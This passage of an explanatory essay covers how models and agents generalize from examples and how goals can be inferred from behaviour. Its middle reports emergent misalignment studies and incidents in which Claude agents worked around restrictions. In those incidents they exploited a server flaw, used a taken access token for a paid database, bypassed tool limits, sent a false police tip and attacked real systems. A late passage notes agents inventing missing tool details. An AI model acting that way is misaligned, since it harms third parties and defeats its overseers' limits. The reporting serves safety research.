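Even π0.7 is less dependable on unfamiliar tasks. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues add that they cannot always tell which tasks are new, because the dataset is so large that a similar skill may appear under another label or in the middle of a different task.

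## What language models and agents take from examples

A large language model is trained on a vast range of human writing before it gets an example of a task, so most of what the example contains is familiar. This familiarity often helps the model find the intended task, but it also makes available many unintended rules that a small network trained from scratch could never learn.

### Sentences that share their words

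One of the best-known shortcuts in language processing comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. In the standard training examples, when every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, the answer was usually yes. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced pairs for which this surface cue gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. After fine-tuning, BERT, a leading pretrained model at the time, judged about 84% of ordinary test pairs correctly but got most of the new pairs wrong.

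McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same examples, varying only the random choices in training. The 100 models scored within about a percentage point of one another on the ordinary test, but their accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. The training examples and the ordinary test were the same for every model, so neither could explain that range.

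Better pretraining helped somewhat. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) cites three papers from 2019 and 2020 in which pretrained models performed better when such cues stopped working. Si and colleagues also tested the word-overlap cue, without fine-tuning, on GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2020.

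### Sixteen examples and two rules

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples that a user puts in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Prompts often contain only a handful of examples, so they can be consistent with even more patterns than a training set is.

Si and colleagues wrote prompts with 16 examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one prompt, positive film reviews had the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the label could stand for the reviewer's opinion or the subject of the review. They then tested models on 1,200 new texts for which the two rules gave different answers, such as positive restaurant reviews. Every answer agreed with exactly one rule, so a model with no preference would follow each rule 50% of the time.

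One study compared two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which had only general pretraining, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also fine-tuned to follow instructions. When the examples were reviews, both models relied much more on the reviewer's opinion than on rival cues such as the review's length or final punctuation mark. When the examples were online comments, neither model clearly relied more on toxicity than on cues such as the race or religion a comment mentioned.

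The two versions differed most on pairs of sentences. In the crossed inference examples, davinci followed word overlap 69.5% of the time, compared with 39.2% for text-davinci-002. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, its better score may come from earlier training on the intended task rather than a better ability to infer that task from a prompt.

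A user might want the unusual rule, so Si and colleagues tried four ways of asking for it. They added an instruction, replaced 0 and 1 with descriptive labels, explained each answer, or swapped half the examples for crossed ones that fitted only the unusual rule. The table shows the percentage of the time that text-davinci-002 followed the unusual rule on the inference data.

| Rule the user wants | No help | Instruction | Descriptive labels | Explanations | Crossed examples |
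|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7 | 70.7 | 95.5 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Second sentence contains a negation | 34.7 | 63.4 | 33.8 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Second sentence is longer or shorter | 27.3 | 34.1 | 22.8 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Words overlap | 39.2 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

An instruction made the model sort texts by genre most of the time, but had no effect when the intended rule was word overlap. Instructions slightly hurt davinci's results on average. The effect of interventions such as instructions depended heavily on the model's existing preference, and they worked best when the model already leaned towards the intended rule or had no strong preference.

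The results with crossed examples are the most surprising. Eight of the 16 examples contradicted the ordinary inference rule, so of the two rules, only word overlap fitted the whole prompt. Text-davinci-002 still followed it only about half the time. Adding the right examples settles which rule is correct, but a model may not adopt it.

One explanation is that a model partly recognises a familiar task in the prompt instead of learning a rule from it. Min and colleagues (2022) tested this by replacing the correct labels in prompts with random ones. The prompts still showed the kind of text and the available labels, but no longer showed which label belonged to which text. Performance barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. Reviews shown with the words "positive" and "negative" were apparently enough to prompt the models to judge opinions.

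Falling back on the familiar task is sensible when labels follow no rule, and it doesn't show that a model would ignore a consistent rule. Flipped labels are a better test. If every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative", a model that only recognises the task will give the usual answers, while a model that learns from the examples will reverse them. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that small models mostly kept to the usual answers, while large ones could follow the reversal. Si and colleagues likewise describe this ability as emerging with scale.

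These models are now several generations old, and the percentages would probably differ for current ones. Prompts can also hold far more than 16 examples, but adding more reviews of the same two kinds would still not separate opinion from subject.

### Insecure code and bad intentions

Examples in a prompt affect one conversation, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so what it learns from narrow examples can affect any conversation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

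The researchers then asked the model about things unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions that the researchers had picked for being revealing, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some called for AI to enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, and this figure is a fairer guide because the questions weren't picked for being revealing.

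A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not itself the cause. To test whether the flawed code had simply weakened GPT-4o's safety training, the researchers fine-tuned another model to comply with harmful requests. That model complied with many of them but rarely gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions more often.

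In the most important control, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it to use in a computer security class. The fine-tuned model still learned to write the same flaws, but it almost never gave misaligned answers.

The difference comes from the requests. Both datasets demonstrate the same code, so a rule such as "write code with these flaws" cannot explain it. A helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, whereas an assistant that slips flaws into a stranger's program is malicious or at least careless. The block demonstrations did not show the trainer's purpose, but here a sentence or two from the user supplied one and changed what the model learned from otherwise identical behaviour.

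The effect of a demonstration depended on the circumstances in which the assistant gave it, but this doesn't prove that the model represents anyone's intentions. Writing flawed code for a class is close to what GPT-4o would have done anyway, so fine-tuning may have had little to change.

### Old names for birds

Bad code has some connection with bad behaviour, but in December 2025 Betley, Cocola and colleagues, a partly overlapping group, reported a similar effect from harmless examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on 208 examples in which a user asked for the name of a bird species and the assistant gave a name people used in the 19th century but don't use now.

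The fine-tuned model then behaved in many other contexts as if it were in the 19th century. It named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. When asked how many states the United States has, it said 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The examples did not mention dates, telegraphs or states.

The same thing happened with other narrow topics. The researchers fine-tuned a model to use German names for cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia, and it behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Inside that model, the researchers found more activity in features related to Israel in general, but not in features related to Israeli food. This suggests that the change was broad, rather than a rule about food that spread to other topics.

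Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data. Let *D* be the examples, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be two rules the model could follow:

P(*R*₁ | *D*) / P(*R*₂ | *D*) = [P(*D* | *R*₁) / P(*D* | *R*₂)] × [P(*R*₁) / P(*R*₂)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the rules predict the examples. The second compares how probable they were beforehand.

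The first comparison is between a 19th-century assistant and an ordinary modern one. If, for illustration, the 19th-century assistant gives an archaic bird name half the time and the modern one does so once in a hundred times, each example with an archaic name multiplies the odds in favour of the 19th-century assistant by 50. Five such examples multiply the odds by more than 300 million, enough to overcome a very strong initial preference for the modern assistant.

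The 19th-century assistant and an assistant that is old-fashioned about birds but modern about everything else predict the 208 examples equally well, so the first ratio is 1 and the examples don't change the odds. The rule the model learns therefore depends entirely on the second ratio, which represents its inductive bias.

The rule about birds may be the more complicated choice for a pretrained model, even though it looks simpler and more cautious to a person. Betley and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1's pretraining included many texts with 19th-century speakers, but presumably none with a speaker who was modern until somebody asked about birds. The model could already produce a 19th-century speaker, but would have had to learn to produce the other kind. The fine-tuning was also brief, with only three passes through the examples, and used a method that changes relatively little in the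 network.

Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on malicious medical advice and compared a version that was misaligned only about medicine with one that was misaligned in general. To perform equally well on the training examples, the narrowly misaligned version needed larger changes to the model's weights. The networks that ignored photographs in favour of digits also learned the rule that was simplest for them, but for a pretrained model the simplest rule can be to imitate a whole character or period of history.

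The explanation came after the results, and Betley and colleagues say they have no general theory for predicting what a narrow dataset will teach. But the explanation can easily be tested. If it is right, mixing in modern answers to other questions should favour the bird-only rule, because a 19th-century assistant would rarely give them. It is hard to know which questions to include, though. Betley and colleagues have the same worry about inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model doesn't take it up in general. They expect it to help only if developers know in advance which behaviour to name.

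Like a robot that picks up anything in a warm colour, the insecure-code and bird-name models learned something broader than their examples, which an ordinary developer would not have intended. Neither model failed at its narrow task, and a crossed test on code or birds would not have exposed a shortcut. A developer who wanted a guide to Victorian ornithology could have asked the bird model hundreds of questions about birds and found nothing wrong.

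The insecure-code model, at least, didn't always follow the broad rule, and most of its answers were still ordinary. Betley and colleagues also warn against assuming that the bird model learned one coherent Victorian character. It may have learned a loose collection of behaviours that have only the period in common.

### Skills that stay in one environment

Fine-tuned chat models can generalize too broadly from narrow training. Language agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, often generalize too little. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what an agent learns in one environment helps it in another.

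They used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and five text-based environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and SearchQA requires the agent to answer questions with a search engine. The agent makes items from the game *Minecraft* in TextCraft, does household chores in AlfWorld, and moves around a grid and handles objects in BabyAI. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task.

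The agents generalised well within an environment. Training the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The next table shows the results when Xi and colleagues trained the model in one environment and tested it in all five.

| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
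| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the 7B model's score by about 41 points in the environment it trained in and by 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained about 51 and 3.3 points. Training usually helped in other environments, sometimes substantially. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by more than 18 points. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the important details and picked the right product from the results.

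Query refinement did not carry over in the same way from household chores. When an agent trained on AlfWorld failed to find an answer in SearchQA, it repeated nearly the same search, got the same results and never recovered.

The worst result was the 7B model's fall from 28.6 to 10.3 on WebShop after training on BabyAI. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude from reading the transcripts that the agent came to depend on the list and couldn't produce valid actions without it. If they are right, the list acted as a surface cue.

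Their own results make this explanation look incomplete. The 3B model received the same training with the same list, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model also improved at TextCraft, which provides no list either. The 7B model may depend on the list, but that dependence may do such damage only under some further condition, such as WebShop's much longer pages. Training in BabyAI with the list hidden would test this explanation directly.

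The drop also occurred when training began from a different starting point. An agent trained first on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, and further training on BabyAI lowered that to 23.0. Training on all five environments, either in sequence or mixed together, gave good results in all five. This helps a developer who knows where an agent will work, but because the agent has trained in all five environments, the results don't show how it would do in a sixth.

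Most of these failures look like lost competence rather than goal misgeneralisation, since an agent that repeats a useless search is not pursuing any goal very effectively. Xi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, sort the failed attempts by type. In every environment, more than 10% of them showed what the paper calls confirmation bias, in which the agent trusted its first conclusion without checking it against what the environment returned. The models tested are small by current standards, so the exact scores matter less than the gap between familiar and unfamiliar environments.

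### Working around a restriction

Much more capable agents now work on live websites, where they fail in different ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took during tests and everyday internal work with access to real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own page-fetching tool.

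Anthropic calls most of this persistence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping a researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database that charged a fee.

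The best-known case fits this account less well. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

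The instructions had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Claude left the fields for a name and contact details blank, which is consistent with following the rule on personal data. A list of forbidden actions is a kind of example set, and most people would infer from this one that Claude should do nothing that affects anyone outside the test. The list also fits the narrower rule of avoiding only those five things. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic thinks Claude was probably producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone, but that Anthropic says its view may change.

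At least three explanations fit most of these incidents, and only the first two are misunderstandings. Claude may have misread the restriction, taking a fee or a technical limit for one more obstacle the task required it to overcome. It may have misread the situation, for instance by treating a live website as part of a test. Or it may have understood both and continued anyway. A log of Claude's actions can look the same in all three cases.

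The incidents also don't show what in training was responsible. The training signal may have been ambiguous. If restrictions rarely got in the way of a task, an agent would have earned the same rewards for learning "finish the task" as for learning "finish the task within the limits." Or the signal may have been wrong because some training tasks rewarded workarounds. As with InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, only the training record could show which explanation is right.

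Anthropic has had trouble using Claude's written reasoning to explain its behaviour. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. In a longer assessment that September, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

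The assessment used a better method, similar to a crossed test. The researchers went back to a chosen point in a transcript, edited the evidence available to the model, and let the model continue from there. If a mistaken belief explains an action, correcting the belief should change the action.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake about permission therefore partly explains why it attacked, though it had made hardly any effort to check.

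Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, was more likely to mention possible harm when there were stronger signs that the systems were real, but its actions stayed much the same, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the evidence, without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but it failed to do so in the middle of a task that a correct interpretation would have ended. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and "misunderstanding" would be too charitable a term.

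Incidents are also weak evidence of how often any of this happens. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for more cases like the four and found none of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is not a useful rate, because in most of those transcripts the model was never in a comparable position. Counting how often the model stopped when it met a restriction would be more informative than listing more cases where it continued.

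The October incidents show that a capable model can behave in ways its developers did not want while doing ordinary work, even when nobody has built a test to provoke it. Editing the transcript could help show whether Claude misunderstood the fee on the state database. If the researcher said outright that the project must pay for its data and Claude still used the token, that would rule out misunderstanding, the most innocent explanation.

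## How a goal can be inferred from behaviour and context

People rarely say everything they want, but others usually understand them anyway. Children can do this before they can say much. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five unfamiliar toys, one of which was a small dumbbell that came apart in the middle. One group of ten children saw the experimenter pull it apart. Another group saw him try three times and fail because his hand slipped off one end or the other. He did not signal failure with words or facial expressions.

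Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. Children who had seen only failed attempts completed the act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen it succeed. The rate was 20% for children who had watched the experimenter handle the toys in other ways, and 24% for those who had seen no demonstration. A system trained by behaviour cloning on the failed attempts would have learned to reproduce the failed movements, such as the hand slipping, instead of completing the act.

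In a second experiment, 60 other children watched either a person or a mechanical device fail to pull the dumbbell apart. The device's pincers moved and slipped much as the hands did. Afterwards, 60% of the children who had watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age use goals to explain the behaviour of people but not of machines.

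The main result has held up better than this explanation of it. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, cite a 1999 replication in which 18-month-olds completed 72% of the acts after seeing failed attempts, though 12-month-olds seldom did. In their own replication the rate was 54%. Other infants saw each toy before and after the act, while a screen hid what the experimenter did in between. They had no failed attempt to interpret but still completed 48% of the acts, so perhaps seeing a loop next to a hook is enough to suggest what to do.

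The experiment had only ten infants in each group, too few to settle the question. The 48% was not significantly different from either the 54% after failed attempts or the 25% after mere handling. Meltzoff's comparison of a person with a mechanical device is evidence against an explanation based only on the toys, since both used the same dumbbell, but a strange machine differs from a person in other ways besides lacking goals.

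### The lamp and the blanket

In a 2002 study, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested whether infants consider why an adult acts in an odd way. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult light a lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead. For some infants, her hands lay free on the table. For others, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the first group used their heads on the lamp, compared with 21% of the second. All the infants also used their hands.

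The proposed explanation was that infants expect people to act efficiently. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason, so using the head might matter. An adult whose hands are full has no better option, so an infant with free hands need not copy her.

The study had only 27 infants, and later researchers have disagreed about what it means. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket simply distracted the infants. In one condition, the adult wore it throughout a five-minute warm-up, kicking a ball to the infant because her hands were occupied. This gave the infants more time to notice that she couldn't use her hands, so they should have rarely copied her, but most did. Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), in *Beyond rational imitation*, compared an adult who spoke to the infant and made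 eye contact with one who ignored the infant.

| Experiment | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original procedure | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, infants used to the blanket | not tested | 73% |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 65% | 24% |
| Király and colleagues, adult ignores the infant | 29% | 44% |

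The original difference therefore reappears when researchers follow the original procedure closely, but it is less reliable when they don't. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant difference in two studies with 63 children. The adults in these studies did not pretend to be cold, so the children had less reason to think that the blanket kept the adults' hands busy. Age may also matter, since Gellén and Buttelmann (2019), in *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life*, report that the effect weakens as infants get older. But the children in one of Heimann and colleagues' studies averaged only 13 months old.

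None of the rival explanations accounts for all the results. *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction* (Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues, 2017) tracked where infants looked and did not find the distraction that Beisert and colleagues proposed, but that result does not explain the 73%. Heimann and colleagues also describe a theory based on posture. Infants need to put their hands on the table to lean forward, so they may copy an adult more readily when her hands are there too. That theory doesn't explain the 73% either, because those infants saw an adult whose hands were under a blanket.

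The infants seem to have learned something like "touch the lamp with your head" rather than the exact movement. Of the 28 infants who used their heads in Király and colleagues' first experiment, only three touched the lamp first with the forehead, and ten used the mouth.

### Goal inference by Bayes' rule

The blanket matters, on the original explanation, because it changes how surprising the head touch is. Bayes' rule, which also helped to explain the bird-name model, expresses this exactly:

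P(goal | behaviour, situation) ∝ P(behaviour | goal, situation) × P(goal)

∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior, the probability an observer gives a goal before seeing any behaviour. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if the person had that goal in that situation. The observer multiplies the two for each possible goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

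Suppose an observer watching someone play CoinRun starts with a probability of 0.7 that the player's goal is to get the coin and 0.3 that it is to reach the end. In ordinary levels the coin is at the end, so the player would act the same way with either goal. If the observed run has a likelihood of 0.9 under each goal, the probability of the coin goal after the run is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27), which is still 0.7.

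In the next level, the coin is off to the side, and the player makes a detour to get it. A player who wants the coin would do this with probability 0.9, and one who only wants to reach the end would do it with probability 0.1. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of the two goals, 0.7 and 0.3, gives 0.63 and 0.03, so the probability that the player wants the coin rises to about 0.95. If the player had run past the coin instead, it would have fallen to about 0.21.

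The same calculation reproduces the reasoning about the lamp. Suppose an infant assigns a prior of 0.3 to the goal "the lamp must be lit with the head" and 0.7 to "the lamp must be lit somehow". An adult with the first goal uses her head with probability 0.9. An adult with the second goal uses her head with probability 0.05 when her hands are free and 0.9 when they are full. Seeing the adult use her head raises the probability of the first goal from 0.3 to 0.89 if her hands are free, but leaves it at 0.3 if they are full.

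An observer also has to consider what the person knows. If scenery hides the coin from the player, even a player who wants it will probably run past, so the observer's estimate should stay at 0.7. An observer who overlooks the scenery will wrongly lower the estimate to 0.21. Recordings of a robot operator's movements usually leave out what the operator noticed, so a learner would have to fill that in itself.

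A network trained by behaviour cloning does not carry out this calculation. Its inductive bias acts somewhat like a prior, but nobody chose that bias to match how often people have each goal.

### Working backwards to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known attempt to make a machine infer goals from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and searching for a reward that would explain it. If it finds the right reward, the system can work out new movements for a new scene where the recorded ones would fail.

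Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally and worked out which rewards would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because it makes every action equally good. To exclude such trivial solutions, they looked for a reward that makes the demonstrated actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, and they favoured small rewards. Both criteria are reasonable, but Ng and Russell chose them rather than inferring them from the demonstrations.

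A more realistic assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In a common version, the probability of choosing an option with value *v* is proportional to e^(β*v*), where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Under this assumption, the zero reward explains consistent choices poorly, because it predicts that the person chooses at random. For ten choices between two options, it gives the observed sequence a probability of about 0.001. A reward under which the person makes each of those choices with probability 0.9 gives the sequence a probability of 0.35, so the evidence favours that reward by about 350 to 1.

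But the formula depends only on β multiplied by *v*. If taking a coin is worth 2, leaving it is worth 0, and β is 1, the player takes the coin with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. If taking the coin is worth −2 and β is −1, which means the player tends to choose the worse option, the product is still 2, so the probability is the same. A player who wants coins would therefore behave identically to one who hates coins but tends to choose badly.

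Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, mistakes included. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward if the planner is chosen to fit. A player who always collects coins may therefore:

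- want coins and be good at getting them
- want to avoid coins and always do the opposite of what would help
- want nothing, and collect coins by reflex.

This problem is deeper than the underdetermination in the block demonstrations, where a crossed test could separate the rules. Here, even a record of what the player would do in every possible situation fits all three explanations. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation, and prove that some of the absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits.

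A system that only copies the player doesn't need to tell the three explanations apart, because the right actions are the same under all of them. The right actions differ when the system can do things the player can't. For example, an assistant that can hand out coins would please the first player by doing so, annoy the second and be no help to the third.

### How far modest assumptions go

Nobody seriously believes the second and third explanations. The modest assumption that people have goals and usually act in ways that serve them is enough to rule out both. Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny this, but they argue that such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

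Modest assumptions can help an observer recognise mistakes. When Meltzoff's experimenter tried to press a button with a stick, he missed it to the left, then to the right, and then too high. If people tend to have one aim and their errors scatter around it, an attempt to hit the button explains these movements much better than a wish to touch those three places, although both fit what he did. Similarly, an observer who assumes that a player's goal stays the same when the lighting changes can better judge whether the player missed a coin or ignored it.

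The reply works less well for mistakes that people make consistently. For example, someone who borrows at a high interest rate every month may care a great deal about having money now, or may misunderstand how interest adds up. Under both explanations, the person has goals and usually acts to serve them. An observer could explain the interest and see whether the borrowing stops, but if it continues, the person may still be misjudging something or may prefer the loan. If the observer asks the person, the answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret, and the observer has to decide whether to trust what the person says or what the person does.

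Inferring a person's goal when they sort blocks or light a lamp requires only assumptions that almost everyone accepts. A system that manages someone's money or health also needs assumptions about which of that person's choices are mistakes, and people disagree about which choices those are.

### Showing and doing

A teacher, unlike someone who is simply being watched, chooses actions partly so that the learner will draw the right conclusion. Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) that people behave differently when showing a task than when just doing it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning programs also learned better from the people who were showing it.

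A learner who knows this can infer more from the same action. Suppose a red block and a blue block lie on a table, and a trainer picks up the red one. The trainer wants either red blocks only or blocks of any colour, and the learner initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5.

1. If the trainer is just doing the task, one who wants any block takes the red one half the time. The likelihoods are 1 and 0.5, and the probability of "red only" rises to 0.67.
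2. If the trainer is teaching and wants any block, taking the red one would leave such a learner only 0.33 sure of that goal. Taking the blue one would make the learner certain.
3. Say this teacher chooses each block in proportion to the confidence it would produce. The chance of choosing red is then 0.33 / (0.33 + 1), or 0.25.
4. A learner who takes this into account compares likelihoods of 1 and 0.25, and the probability of "red only" rises to 0.8.

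If the trainer picks red five times in a row, the first kind of learner reaches 0.97 and the second reaches 0.999.

Now suppose the trainer was clearing the table rather than teaching, would have taken any block, and kept starting with the red one because it was nearer. If this trainer takes the red block first 90% of the time, five red blocks should raise the probability of "red only" to just 0.63. Both learners are overconfident, but the one that assumed a lesson is further off because it mistook a convenient choice for a deliberate signal.

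The opposite error, mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour, does less harm because the learner still moves towards the right answer, only more slowly. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that when a person and a robot share an objective, if the robot can't tell whether the person is teaching, it is safer assuming they are not.

Infants seem to make this distinction. In the last row of the table, the adult came in without looking at the infant, lit the lamp with her head three times and left. These infants watched her for about as long as the other infants did, but they did not copy her more often when her hands were free. *The development of social learning* (2024) reviews other experiments in which infants imitated more after an adult called their name or made it clear that the action was for them.

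Király and colleagues argue that infants take eye contact and speech as signs that the adult is about to show them something worth learning, and then treat an inefficient action as part of the lesson. They proposed this partly because the original explanation was too flexible. Under it, infants were being rational both when they copied an adult whose hands were free and when they didn't copy one whose hands were full.

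The adult who had addressed the infants also stayed while they played with the lamp, so they might have copied her to please her. A second experiment makes this less likely. A week after the adult gave a demonstration with her hands free, 69% of infants used their heads when she was there and 50% when she was not, which is not a significant difference in groups this small. When she addressed the infants but stopped just short of the lamp, so that it never lit, only one in 14 copied her, so being taught was not enough without a visible goal.

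Training data for machines mixes behaviour meant to teach with behaviour that was not. A person who records robot demonstrations is teaching in a sense, but is often following a fixed procedure. Operators who always began packing a fast-food order with two burgers on the table did not mean to show that the number mattered. Much of the text and video on the internet comes from people who had no learner in mind. Trainers can leave a system less to guess by also giving it documents that explain the demonstrations.

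### Guessing what a user wants

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about why people do things, which gives them a much richer prior than a small network has. In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use this knowledge to work out what people were doing on their phones. For two months in 2024, 90 volunteers let a phone manufacturer record their taps, swipes and typing, and wrote a short note about their intention when they switched between apps. The models received a description of each action and had to divide the stream into tasks and identify the purpose of each.

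Yan and colleagues scored each answer by how similar its meaning was to the reference intention, with 1 for a perfect match. Models without special training scored between 0.11 and 0.32. Four small open models scored 0.47 to 0.50 after fine-tuning on other recordings and a larger set of artificial ones. Scores for predicting what the user would want next improved less, with the best rising from 0.36 to 0.42.

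Some of the improvement in the first task probably came from learning the expected format. Most of the models that weren't fine-tuned divided fewer than a quarter of the tasks correctly, while the fine-tuned ones divided nearly all of them correctly. A measure of shared wording also rose from below 10 to about 50 out of 100. The commercial models in the test, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can infer.

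More recent tests give agents a request that is ambiguous or leaves something out. *AM-Bench* (2026) takes tasks with complete instructions and removes the goal, the context or the constraints, or makes them ambiguous. Unclear goals made agents less likely to complete the task. Unclear constraints had little effect on completion, but agents broke the constraints more often, which a user who checks only whether the task is done would miss.

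An agent can also reach the correct result by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives agents a web browser, images from a user's point of view and requests that could refer to more than one item. Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 attempts. The researchers then read each success up to the moment when the agent chose an item. In 69 of the 78, at least two items still fitted the request. In only three, the agent had asked a question and received an answer that identified the item, and in another three the evidence was already sufficient.

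The agents may have based their guesses on a sensible prior about what people usually mean. Even if all 34 failures were also choices between items that fitted equally well, the agents would have been right in 69 of 103 such cases, which is better than tossing a coin. But such a prior doesn't help a user who wants something less usual.

### Asking instead of guessing

When a request is ambiguous, an agent can ask the user what they meant, which the imitators in Toyer and colleagues' block world could not do. Whether it should ask depends on the expected harm from guessing. Suppose an agent is 70% sure which of two files a user wants deleted, and deleting the wrong one would be ten times as bad as interrupting the user. If an interruption counts as 1 unit of harm, guessing has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10, or 3, so the agent should ask if the answer would resolve the ambiguity. If the agent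 is 95% sure, the expected harm from guessing falls to 0.5, and it should go ahead without asking.

Agents tend to ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which all ten language models had this problem, and it got worse as conversations grew longer. In another study it reviews, agents that lacked a detail needed to use a tool tended to make one up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 office tasks each, with information missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through the work, when an agent may already have done a lot based on a wrong assumption.

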